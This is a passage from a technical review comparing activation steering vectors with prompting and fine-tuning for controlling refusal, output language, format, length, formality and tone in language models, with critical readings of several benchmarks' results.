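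The range of steering strengths tested also matters. Two studies compared difference-in-means with a vector taken from a linear classifier trained to separate activations with the behaviour from those without it. Both steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat at layer 13 and tested refusal with multiple-choice questions.

| Study | Strengths tried, difference-in-means | Strengths tried, classifier | Accuracy, difference-in-means | Accuracy, classifier |
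|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im and Li | 0.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 3 | 90% | 80% |
| Ding and colleagues | −2 to 2 | −2 to 24 | 78% | 82% |

Im and Li gave both vectors the same range of multipliers, but they observed that the classifier vector is much shorter, so the same multiplier moves the activations less. When Ding and colleagues allowed larger multipliers for the classifier vector and settled on 20, its disadvantage disappeared.

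The range of strengths tested may not be the whole explanation. The two studies may scale their vectors differently, and even difference-in-means scored 12 points lower in the second. The accuracies also move in steps of two points, which is consistent with 50 test questions, so the classifier's four-point lead would be only two answers. Still, a range that suits one vector can make another perform badly, and a best strength at the edge of the range is a sign that the search stopped too early.

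### Data and instructions

Methods also differ in how much data they receive. *CLaS-Bench* used 10 million tokens per language for difference-in-means, 500,000 for PCA and 100,000 for linear discriminant analysis. It attributes these differences to computing requirements and notes that they may affect comparability. Wu and colleagues prepared the same 144 examples per concept for every trained method, half with the concept and half without. Fine-tuning could use only the half with the concept, and full fine-tuning required so much compute that they tested it on 20 concepts instead of 500.

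Giving every method the same amount of data is one standard of fairness, but it favours methods that need few examples. A company with plenty of data would rather know how well each method does at its best. Testing each method with several amounts of data allows both comparisons. Wu and colleagues did this for ReFT-r1, their own trained vector, using 6 to 144 examples, and found that its scores levelled off as the number of examples grew. Ding and colleagues rebuilt their difference-in-means and classifier vectors from a tenth of the data, and refusal scores stayed within 4% of the originals. For simple vectors, unequal data may therefore matter less than unequal tuning. The same may not hold for fine-tuning, which changes far more parameters.

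A vector's measured effect also depends on whether the prompt already contains the instruction. Suppose a model answers in German 5% of the time with neither the instruction nor the vector, 80% with the instruction alone, 70% with the vector alone and 85% with both. The vector adds 65 points when the instruction is absent and only five when it is present. The first figure shows whether the vector can replace the instruction, and the second shows whether it is worth adding to it. Comparing the combination with the instruction alone therefore cannot show that vectors work better than prompts.

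A third possibility is that the prompt opposes the vector. When Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards corrigibility, they used a system prompt (text that sets a model's behaviour before the conversation begins) that instructed the model never to let users change it. So when the model refused to adopt a more formal tone, the vector had failed to override an explicit instruction, which is harder than changing a default behaviour.

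### Four requirements from 2024

Pres and colleagues were among the first to set out what a sound evaluation of activation steering needs. They listed four properties:

1. It tests open-ended text, as in real use.
2. It takes account of the probabilities the model gives to different continuations.
3. It allows comparison across behaviours.
4. It includes an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

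They illustrated the second property with myopia, the preference for immediate rewards, and their example shows that a single sampled answer can hide a large effect. They asked a model steered towards myopia to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year, and the sampled answer was to wait. But at the word that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words.

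Their own test used 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, each with one continuation that matched the behaviour and one that did not. After putting the log-probabilities on a common scale, they measured how much steering raised those of the matching continuations and lowered those of the others. They focused mainly on examples where the unsteered model was least likely to show the behaviour.

On the hardest quarter of these examples, the method of Li and colleagues raised truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered false ones by 0.08. Contrastive activation addition, the form of difference-in-means introduced by Panickssery and colleagues, did worse. Steering towards corrigibility lowered unwanted continuations by 0.04 but also lowered wanted ones by 0.01. Steering towards myopia lowered them by 0.05 and 0.02 respectively. The method did better at suppressing hallucination, mostly by making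 false continuations less likely. Pres and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overrated contrastive activation addition.

The evidence for this is modest. It comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, with steering strength fixed at 2 and no comparison with prompting or fine-tuning. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the test measures the probability Llama 2 assigns to another model's text, and the paper acknowledges that this does not fully meet its first requirement. The test also does not measure fluency. The paper's list of requirements remains more useful than its measurements. Wu and colleagues cited the paper when they argued for larger tests on free text, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines.

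### Stress tests at a fixed strength

Ding and colleagues examined whether a vector keeps working when conditions change and nobody retunes it. They chose a strength for each vector on separate calibration data and kept it fixed from then on. Each combination of vector and model then faced three tests, which they call gates:

- **Control.** The average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and be at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the effect must vary little between questions.
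- **Retained abilities.** Average accuracy on the four collections of general questions may fall by no more than two percentage points.
- **Robustness.** The vector must keep at least 80% of its original score in the worst of six stress tests.

One stress test builds the vector from a tenth of the data. The others change the question by giving the model a role, adding a rule that may conflict with the steering, relabelling options A and B as 1 and 2, translating the text into Chinese, or encoding it in Base64, which makes it look like random letters and digits.

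The full set of stress tests covers only refusal, with two types of vector on four models. The last column of the table leaves out Base64.

| Model | Vector | Score before stress | Change in general accuracy (points) | Worst share kept, all six | Worst share kept, without Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | +1.5 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Classifier | 0.77 | −11.3 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
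| Llama 2 13B Chat | Difference-in-means | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Classifier | 0.75 | −6.0 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Difference-in-means | 0.66 | −1.8 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Classifier | 0.65 | −7.3 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 7B | Difference-in-means | 0.58 | +0.3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 7B | Classifier | 0.64 | −5.3 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

None of the eight combinations of method and model passes the control gate. The clearest difference between the methods is on the abilities gate, where difference-in-means passes on all four models and the classifier vector passes on none. Only difference-in-means on Gemma passes the robustness gate.

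The control gate is too strict to show which steering method is better. In the unstressed results, none of the 128 combinations of eight behaviours, four models and four types of vector meets all the thresholds. These failures may still give users a reason not to rely on steering.

The robustness results depend almost entirely on Base64. Seven of the eight combinations would pass without it, instead of one. Base64 lowers every score to between 0.46 and 0.51, about the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options. A small model that can't decode Base64 would score the same with or without steering, so these results may reflect lost comprehension rather than fragile vectors. The one pass is also misleading, because Gemma's score started so low that falling from 0.58 to 0.48 counts as keeping 83% of it. Any combination that starts below 0.625 can fall to chance and still pass.

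For the 7-billion-parameter Llama, the results without stress tests are identical for hallucination and corrigibility in all 15 entries, probably because of a copying error. Such an error would explain why the PCA vector's accuracy on hallucination seems to rise from 0.28 to at least 0.62 under four stress tests. The large losses reported for hallucination on this model are unreliable because they are calculated from these suspect figures.

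Pres and colleagues had found that multiple-choice results can fail to carry over to free text, but Ding and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. They also didn't run the same tests on prompted or fine-tuned models. A prompt might lose just as much when someone adds a conflicting rule or translates the question, so the results don't show whether vectors are more fragile than the alternatives.

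## Which method best controls the language a model writes in?

No method is best on every model. *CLaS-Bench*, the comparison that covers the most languages, tested two models with 8 billion parameters each. A difference-in-means vector controlled the output language much better than prompting on one model and worse on the other. The vector worked about equally well on both, so most of the difference comes from how well prompting worked.

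### The CLaS-Bench results

The benchmark has 70 open-ended questions, from the basics of quantum computing to how a medieval knight would introduce himself at a banquet. Google Translate produced versions of the English originals in 31 other languages, and native speakers corrected them. For each target language, the steered model has to answer all 32 versions of every question in that language, for example a Korean question in Swahili. This makes 2,240 answers per target language. The main score is again the harmonic mean of the language and relevance scores.

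The benchmark compares two prompts with six ways of changing activations. One of the six works on neurons, which are single numbers in a layer's intermediate calculations. It measures how often each neuron is active in each language and selects those active mainly in one language or a few. To steer towards German, it boosts the German neurons by an amount based on their average activation on German text, and it can also switch off those of other languages. Another method computes a difference in means over sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations.

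The table gives the published averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, followed by plain averages of the scores for each language. The Aya Expanse column also shows plain averages.

| Method | Llama, as published | Llama, plain average | Llama, without English | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 84.5 | 81.9 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Language neurons | 80.1 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 84.2 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 90.2 |
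| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Classifier vector | 48.6 | 41.5 | 39.8 | 15.0 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 42.3 | 37.6 | 37.2 | not tested |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 11.1 |
| PCA | 15.1 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 7.1 |

On Llama, using the plain average reverses the order of the two prompts, but difference-in-means still leads the better one by 16 points. Picking the better wording for each language after seeing the results favours prompting, yet prompting still scores only 69.9. Combining language and relevance answer by answer would also keep difference-in-means ahead, with a score of at least 69 against at most 55 for the prompts.

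Prompting beats the difference-in-means vector on Llama for six languages: Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. The better prompt averages 70 on both these six and the other 26. The vector averages 38 on the six and 92 on the rest, so prompting wins on the six because the vector does worse there.

In the worst cases, the vector has almost no effect. It produced Tibetan in only 4.5% of answers, and 3.1% of the questions were already in Tibetan. The answers still scored 79 out of 100 for relevance, so Llama mostly kept writing sensible text in some other language. Llama may have learned too little Tibetan for a vector to bring out, or the layer and strength may have been wrong for Tibetan, since the benchmark used the same ones for every language.

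The prompts also work less well in these languages than they seem to. Asked in English to respond in Maltese, Llama did so 94.8% of the time, but its responses scored only 54 for relevance. The low score may be partly due to the judge, Qwen3-8B, a small model that may not read Maltese well. Language identifiers are also less reliable for rare languages.

### Did Llama ignore the instruction?

With English as the target, both prompts score 7.1 on Llama. Relevance is about 0.926, so we can solve the harmonic mean for the share of answers in English:

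share = (0.071 × 0.926) / (2 × 0.926 − 0.071) ≈ 0.037

This matches the published language score of 3.7%, or about 83 of the 2,240 answers. But 70 of the questions were in English. If Llama answered all of those in English, it switched to English for only about 13 of the other 2,170.

A model that never received the instruction would behave much the same way. Aya Expanse answered in English 89.1% of the time with the same prompt. The agreement between the two prompts on Llama isn't independent evidence, because both read "Respond in English" when English is the target.

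The results for other languages are strange too. The table shows the percentage of answers in the target language.

| Target | Llama, prompt in English | Llama, difference-in-means | Aya Expanse, prompt in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 95.8 | 51.7 | 98.8 |
| Maltese | 94.8 | 8.7 | 93.5 |
| Georgian | 91.9 | 21.3 | 98.2 |
| German | 55.7 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Korean | 27.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
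| English | 3.7 | 96.3 | 89.1 |

Llama did best on Maltese and worst on English, the opposite of what we would expect if it lacked the ability to write in the requested language. A bug that dropped the instruction at random can't explain this, because it would have hurt Maltese as much as Korean. Llama may tend to stay in the language of the question unless the instruction names an unusual one. The benchmark's code may also have assembled the prompts wrongly for some languages, which seems the more likely explanation for English. The published scores can't show which explanation is right, but anyone can use the public code to inspect the exact inputs.

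Leaving out English raises the prompts' scores by about two points and does not change which family of methods ranks first. Their weakness on German, Chinese and Korean matters much more. At the same relevance, the English-language prompt would match the vector's score of 84.5 if it produced the right language 81% of the time instead of 55%. On Aya Expanse, it produced the right language 95% of the time.

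### The opposite ranking on Aya Expanse

In the appendix of *CLaS-Bench*, the better of the two prompts beats difference-in-means on Aya Expanse for 30 of the 32 languages, all except Tibetan and English. This contradicts the abstract's claim that difference-in-means "consistently outperforms all other methods" across languages. Scoring answer by answer would also keep the prompts ahead, but narrowly, with at least 82 for either prompt and at most 81 for the difference-in-means vector.

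The vector's average language score is 83.5% on Llama and 80.7% on Aya Expanse, while the prompts' scores rise from about 54% on Llama to more than 90% on Aya Expanse. The two models therefore differ mainly in how well they follow a short instruction. Aya Expanse is multilingual, which may explain why it does better. For someone choosing a method, the sensible first step is to ask the model for German, because a vector can add little if the model already answers reliably in German.

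No one has shown that Llama needs a steering vector to write in the requested language. The benchmark's prompts put a short instruction after the question. They did not include a longer instruction, such as one telling the model to use German even though the question is in Russian, or an instruction in the system prompt.

### Steering and prompting together

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) steers seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters between English, Chinese and Spanish. Srivastav applies PCA to a model's activations on sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, and keeps the direction that best separates the languages. At a strength of 1, steering shifts an activation along this direction by the average distance between the two languages.

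This is quite different from the PCA method in *CLaS-Bench*, which captures variation within the target language and doesn't necessarily capture what distinguishes it from other languages. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, even though PCA comes last in one and works well in the other.

Srivastav compared prompting with steering on Qwen 3.5-2B. From English to Chinese, prompting succeeded in 83% of cases, steering in 90%, and the two together in 95%. From Chinese to English, all three succeeded every time, which makes Llama's failure to switch to English even odder. Steering's seven-point lead may partly reflect tuning, since Srivastav searched over many layers and strengths. The combined result is more useful because it suggests that adding a vector can work in some cases where the instruction alone fails.

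Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (*Want Better Synthetic Data?*, 2026) also added language vectors to prompts, but to generate better training data. They had four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters write labelled example texts in 11 languages, then trained a small classifier on those texts, since better texts should produce a better classifier. Depending on the model and layer, language vectors raised the classifier's average F1 by 1.7 to 3.2 points when the prompt contained no examples, and by 1.2 to 2.7 points when it contained some.

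These gains may have little to do with controlling the language. Cegin and colleagues built a second kind of vector from the difference between human-written text and text machine-translated into another language and back. This comparison kept the language constant, yet the gains without examples were similar or larger, at 2.0 to 4.6 points. For both kinds of vector, they also used validation data to choose among four strengths, and choosing the best of four generated datasets can help even if the vector does nothing.

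### What happens to the meaning

Srivastav also measured whether the model could still answer questions while writing in Chinese. The test again used Qwen 3.5-2B, with 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Easy. An answer is valid if the scoring program can find a final choice in it.

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese (%) | Correct (%) | Valid answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
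| Prompt | 70.5 | 85.5 | 99.0 |
| Moderate steering | 98.0 | 80.5 | 87.0 |
| Strong steering | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Strong steering gets a perfect language score but answers none of the questions. Moderate steering produces much more Chinese than prompting does. Prompting is more accurate, though Srivastav found that the difference was not statistically significant.

For a user who wants correct answers in Chinese, moderate steering works better than prompting, at least on this small model. At most 70.5% of the prompted answers can be correct and contain Chinese reasoning, because only 70.5% contain Chinese reasoning at all. With moderate steering, at least 78.5% must do both, because 80.5% are correct and only 2% lack Chinese reasoning. Most of the accuracy lost to steering comes from formatting. Among the 174 steered answers with a valid final choice, 92.5% are correct.

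Multiple-choice accuracy can't show whether longer answers keep their meaning, so a judge model compared 800 steered answers with unsteered answers from the same model, without labels showing which was which. In one of the best groups, Chinese to English on Qwen 3.5-2B, it rated the facts as preserved in 13 answers (72.2%) and contradicted in two (11.1%), but the group has only 18 answers. There is also no matching figure for prompted answers, and a prompt that changes the language might alter some facts too.

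In one such error, the prompt was a Chinese news sentence about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize. The unsteered model confirmed in Chinese that Dylan had won the 2016 prize for literature, but the steered model wrote in fluent English that he had never won it. The steered answer would pass a language classifier and most checks for broken text.

The damage from steering depends heavily on the layer. Srivastav tested 20 combinations of model and direction across several models, steering at every layer. In all 20, strong steering in the later layers led to repetition or other breakdowns, typically starting about three-quarters of the way through the network. This is a problem because language vectors often work best in later layers.

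### An accurate classifier can make a poor vector

Identifying a language from a model's activations is much easier than changing the language the model writes in. In *CLaS-Bench*, classifiers identified the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers onwards. Yet steering with vectors taken from classifiers scored only 48.6, and 15.0 on Aya Expanse. The vectors hardly affected Aya Expanse's answers, since relevance stayed at 94 but only 9% of answers were in the target language.

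A classifier can separate German from other text using any difference between them, even one that the model's later layers don't use to choose the next word. Steering along such a difference changes the classifier's prediction but not the model's output.

Michaelov and colleagues got better results from classifiers by calculating how far to push. Their method, LiSeCo, moves each activation just far enough for the classifier to assign it to the target language. If w is the classifier's direction, h the activation and c the score the classifier must reach, the shortest step is

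θ = ((c − w·h) / ‖w‖²) × w

Suppose w is (2, 0), h is (1, 3) and c is 6. The current score is 2, so the step is (2, 0), and the new activation (3, 3) scores exactly 6. An activation that already meets the requirement stays where it is, whereas a fixed vector would still push it further.

One study compared LiSeCo with difference-in-means on eight models and 12 language pairs. Each model read the start of a short story in one language and had to finish it in another, with no instruction to switch. A continuation counted as a success only if it was in the target language, its wording was about as predictable as normal text in that language, and its meaning was closer to a plausible ending than to an implausible one. If each measure were averaged separately, a method could score well on all three even if few of its continuations met all three conditions.

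To judge predictability, they used a simple model based on counts of short word sequences, because a neural network might have rewarded repetition.

LiSeCo did better on five models, difference-in-means did better on two, and the two methods roughly tied on the last. One LiSeCo setting worked well on most models, while difference-in-means needed a separate choice of layer for each. But on EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, LiSeCo worked only when steering into English or from English to Spanish. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that LiSeCo's classifier had found regions that do not control the output. The task deliberately left out instructions and the study had no prompting baseline, so the results can rank vectors but can't show whether any of them works better than asking for the language in the prompt.

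Sparse-autoencoder features also give mixed results. Chou and colleagues changed the output language of two Gemma 2 models by adjusting a single feature, succeeding in up to 90% of cases. On Llama, the feature-based method in *CLaS-Bench* produced the right language in only 29.5% of answers.

These two figures are closer than they seem. The 90% is the best case among four target languages, all with plenty of training data, while the 29.5% is an average over 32. The CLaS-Bench method reached 83.5% for Chinese but only 5.3% for Japanese. The benchmark may also have steered too weakly, because its text gives 15 as the best strength for this method but its table of settings lists 5. Anyone who cites the 42.3 as evidence against sparse autoencoders should check which strength produced it.

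### Why language suits vectors

A steering vector adds the same push at every token, so it works best when the behaviour needs the same push throughout. Language fits this condition unusually well because almost every word of a German answer is German, whereas an instruction to end with a particular phrase applies to only a few words. The first few German words also become part of the text the model is continuing, which makes more German likely.

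Language also seems to be encoded roughly linearly in the activations. Simple classifiers can separate languages almost perfectly, and in *CLaS-Bench* a plain difference of averages worked better than more elaborate statistics. The vectors for the Romance languages Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian and Romanian point in similar directions, as do those for the Germanic languages.

The effect depends on the particular direction used. In one of Srivastav's tests on Qwen 3.5-2B, the language direction raised the proportion of Chinese characters to 99.4%, while a random direction of the same size raised it to only 2.7%. In some larger Qwen models, however, random directions also noticeably shifted the output from Chinese to English. A switch to English is therefore weaker evidence that a vector has captured language than a switch away from English.

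It also helps that a sentence's content is partly separate from its language. Many researchers believe that models represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever the language. Michaelov and colleagues rely on this idea when they look for the smallest possible step. If the nearest point in the German region represents the same content, a short step changes only the language, while a long one may also change the meaning. The Dylan example shows that this does not always work.

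*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes a basin as a region of activations that later layers tend to pull together. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into separate basins. On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, and a push can fall short of the target basin or overshoot it.

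They tested this on 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia text by checking whether the model's most likely next token was Chinese:

- The plain difference between the Chinese and English averages gave Chinese 59% of the time.
- Tuning one strength for all tokens raised this to 68%.
- Choosing the strength for each token so that it landed in the Chinese basin gave 69%.
- The best strength for each token, chosen with hindsight, gave 79%.

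Most of the improvement came from ordinary tuning. The basins added only one point here and three points on text from other websites, so they support the theory more than they improve the method. The test also measures only the next token, so it does not show whether a whole answer would make sense.

English had the largest basin of the three languages. This would fit Srivastav's finding that steering towards English is easier than steering away from it. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 36.5% of outputs across all tested layers and strengths were successful and not repetitive when the target was English, compared with 13.7% when it was Chinese. This asymmetry appeared in every model tested in both directions between English and another language, but not between Chinese and Spanish. A benchmark with English as its main target would therefore overstate the reliability of vectors.

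### The missing comparison with fine-tuning

Nobody seems to have directly compared how well prompts, steering vectors and well-trained fine-tuned models control output language. *CLaS-Bench* includes no fine-tuned model, and neither do the experiments by Srivastav or Michaelov and colleagues. Ostermann and colleagues describe the same gap in steering research as a whole.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a comparison in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. Their method, CLAS, keeps the steering vector fixed but learns to calculate its strength from the current activation. They compared it with LoRA and with ReFT, which trains small changes to the activations, on four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of the 11 tasks was to turn English into Chinese or French without an instruction to do so.

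Hsu and colleagues conclude that CLAS matches or exceeds LoRA and ReFT when training data is scarce, but they draw this conclusion from all 11 tasks together, and most of those have nothing to do with output language. Each task had only 50 test prompts. Every method had just ten example answers per task for training, though CLAS could also find its direction using 200 more labelled prompts that LoRA and ReFT had no way to use.

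Ten examples are a realistic number for someone who wants a quick fix, and labelled prompts are easy to collect. But data for training a model to write in a particular language is rarely scarce. A company that wants a model to answer in German, for example, could train it on thousands of examples. It is an open question whether a vector would still perform as well as fine-tuning with that much data.

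## Which method best controls format, length, formality and topic?

A written instruction controls format far better than a steering vector. For length, reading level and topic, an instruction combined with a steering vector of moderate strength works better than the instruction alone, at least on small models. No method is clearly best for formality, because the studies that steered it did not compare their vectors with a plain request to write formally. In one study, fine-tuning controlled reading level and formality better than prompting, but that study did not test steering vectors.

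### Format

Stolfo and colleagues tested format control with 163 IFEval prompts. These cover 13 types of instruction, such as JSON output, lowercase letters, no commas and a required closing sentence. They tested four models, Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

When the prompt left out the instruction, adding a vector raised accuracy from about 10% to about 30%. The written instruction alone reached 60% to 90%, depending on the model. Adding the vector to the written instruction noticeably raised accuracy further on two of the four models, but only the gain on Phi-3 was statistically significant. Smaller gains on the other models could still be real. A vector has to fix at least eight of the 163 answers, or about five percentage points, to meet the study's threshold of p < 0.01, even if it breaks none.

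The vectors failed completely on some types of instruction. Stolfo and colleagues searched for the best layer for each type and applied no vector if no layer helped. When the prompt omitted the written instruction, they found no useful layer on any model for three types: a closing sentence, a set number of sections, and a choice between fixed answers. For JSON, a vector helped only on Mistral. The search used eight validation prompts per type, so it could have missed modest benefits.

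A vector can't always replace an instruction. For example, prompts that tell the model to end with a particular sentence each give a different one, such as "Hope you agree with me". The vector is an average over all of them, so at best it can push the model towards adding some closing remark. Similarly, a vector can't replace a request for exactly six bullet points, because nothing in it specifies six.

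A fairer test of vectors would leave out instructions that depend on such details. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) gives results for the format prompts with and without five such types of instruction. Removing them lowers the accuracy of unsteered models from 6.8–11.9% to 1.6–7.1%. Many of the unsteered models' accidental successes therefore come from the instructions that a vector is least able to convey.

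Another approach strengthens the written instruction instead of replacing it. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) steers the values the model stores for the instruction's tokens. This requires rewriting each IFEval prompt to separate the task from the instruction. The rewriting alone lowered average accuracy from 78.3% to 77.5%, so a gain of a point or less on IFEval may come more from wording than from steering.

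To measure side effects, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about each request and use them to grade the answers. Steering lowered these grades slightly, by about as much as adding the written instruction did. Some answers were much worse than the averages suggest. When steered towards capital letters, Phi-3 wrote a list that kept repeating the same few sentences about a villain's redemption. In another answer, it included Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the 13 colonies.

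Some of these failures come from tuning against an incomplete scorer. IFEval's section check, for example, tests whether the sections are there but not whether they contain anything, so tuning for the highest score can result in a vector that is too strong. Stolfo and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any setting that produced text with very low perplexity, a sign of repetition.

### Length and banned words

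A vector for length does not need a number to be useful, because brevity is a matter of degree. Stolfo and colleagues built one from instructions such as "Be concise" and tried it on Phi-3 at several strengths. These are the results for one request, a film plot involving a dream, a fist fight and a superpower:

| Steering strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
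| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

They then gave the model 200 requests with a written limit of one to five sentences. Adding the vector at a strength of 20 significantly improved compliance at all five limits.

This is weaker evidence for steering than it seems. The instruction sets a maximum, so anything that shortens the answers will raise the score, even if the model gets no better at counting sentences. Also, the prompt contained only the limit, while the vector added the effect of "Be concise". The study did not test a prompt with both the limit and "Be concise", which would have been a fairer comparison.

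Banning a word was harder. Stolfo and colleagues first built vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer". They then converted each vector into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary, which showed that adding the vector would have made the banned word more likely.

Difference-in-means captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of prompts, and the most obvious difference here is that one set mentions the word. The solution was to subtract a vector built from requests to include the word. This worked on both models tested, Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma 2, when the prompt did not mention the ban. When the prompt did mention it, steering added a significant further gain only on Gemma. One prompt asked about the steps for documenting something and banned the word "step". The unsteered model still wrote "By following these steps", while the steered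 one wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". Stronger steering removed more of the banned words but gradually lowered answer quality.

Not every prohibition causes this problem. A vector built directly from "no commas" instructions helped on all four models in the validation tests. Still, anyone who builds a vector from a negative instruction should check which tokens it promotes before using it.

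### Formality

In 2024, Scalena and colleagues compared language, formality and safety on the same model, Mistral 7B. They built their vectors from prompts containing four example answers with the desired property or its opposite, and steered every layer at once. The best strength depended on the property:

| Property | What worked |
|---|---|
| Italian, French and Spanish; safe answers | A strength of 1, with almost no cost in fluency |
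| Chinese; unsafe answers | High strengths that faded over the course of the answer |
| Formal and informal style | No clear choice, since even weak steering raised perplexity sharply |

A study that uses one strength for every behaviour will therefore favour some behaviours over others. But the high perplexity for formality does not show that steering damaged the text, because Scalena and colleagues measured the steered model's perplexity on an answer that the model had written with examples in its prompt. A steered model that would write something different but equally fluent gets a bad (high) score. In their Italian experiment, the fluent English answer beginning "Due to the arid climate" scored 26.75, while the scrambled Italian scored 5.09.

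Kialy and colleagues took a different approach to formality in 2026. They collected words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" and "sick", in English, Hebrew and Russian, and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active more often when a word was used as slang. Ten features ranked among the top 100 in all three languages at one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The team averaged these ten features to make the steering vector.

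The vector also worked in six languages that were not used to find it, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic. Average formality in these languages fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the change came from steering towards informality. Given the opening "Yo, that party was...", the model continued with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" when steered towards formality, and with "LIT last night!" when steered towards informality.

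Steering controlled individual answers much less precisely. The correlation between steering strength and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese, so a linear fit on strength explains at most about a quarter of the variation in scores. About 10% of the answers also switched language, usually to English. A random set of features did not produce the same shift, which suggests the vector captures something about style. However, the study had no prompting baseline, and a 9-billion-parameter model can probably write casually if asked.

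### Topic, sentiment and reading level

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) provide the most direct comparison of prompts and vectors on style in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise conversations, news and scientific papers. Difference-in-means vectors pushed the summaries towards a topic, a positive or negative tone, or simpler or harder language. The prompts added a phrase such as "using simple and easy to understand language".

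The table shows their results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on news articles. Strengths of 1 and 2 refer to steering in the direction named in each row.

| Target | Neutral prompt | Prompt with the instruction | Vector, strength 1 | Vector, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (higher is more focused) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive tone (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
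| Negative tone (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Simpler language (school grade) | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Harder language (school grade) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 14.3 |

The reading levels come from a single trained scorer. Braun and colleagues' main table averages them with results from a second scorer, which gives easier text higher numbers, so those averages are hard to interpret.

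At a strength of 1, the vector roughly matches the prompt on topic, negative tone and simpler language, and does worse on the other two. At a strength of 2, it clearly beats the prompt on topic and tone. But by then the writing has usually suffered. In a separate check on 250 summaries, apparently steered for reading level, GPT-5 mini rated how faithful they were to the source and how fluent they were, from 0 to 1:

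| Strength | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Larger models tolerated stronger steering. Changing the tone damaged the text more gradually than steering towards toxic language did. Prompting had almost no effect on quality.

The higher topic scores at a strength of 2 need particular caution. Most of the topic measures count words associated with the topic, so a summary that repeats those words scores well. Braun and colleagues saw this kind of repetition of words linked to the steering direction at high strengths.

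Steering for tone also changed the facts. One article reported that the airline Finnair was criticised on social media after wrongly claiming that it did not fly over Ukraine. With positive steering at a strength of 1.5, the 1-billion-parameter Llama wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers", which a sentiment classifier would count as a success.

Combining a prompt with a weak vector gave the best balance. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the combination moved the average tone to about 0.5 in either direction at a strength of 0.5. The vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same, and most of the damage begins above 1. The combination still lost quality at high strengths, sometimes more than the vector alone.

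Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off at any token where the activations already showed more of the behaviour than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

Steering vectors gave stronger control than prompting on the smaller models, but the two methods were about equal on the larger ones, which follow instructions better. The prompts used one fixed wording for each target, so a more emphatic request might have narrowed the gap. The study did not include fine-tuning.

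### Several behaviours at once

Users often want several things at once, such as a short answer in German. Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 towards two behaviours at a time, pairing a format with a shorter length, and lowercase letters with avoiding a word. Both behaviours improved in each case. They added each vector at its own layer because earlier work had found that merging several vectors into one mostly failed.

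Scalena and colleagues tried to make a model give informal or unsafe answers in a chosen language. When the prompt contained examples with both properties, the model used the right language, but its answers mostly lacked the other property. Steering vectors produced both. However, the prompt included no explanation of what the examples were meant to show, so this is no evidence that vectors work better than a clear instruction.

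Their main proposal was to recalculate the strength for each property at every token. The method compares the model's next-token probabilities without steering, p, with those under strong steering, q:

α = min(Σ p log(p/q), 2)

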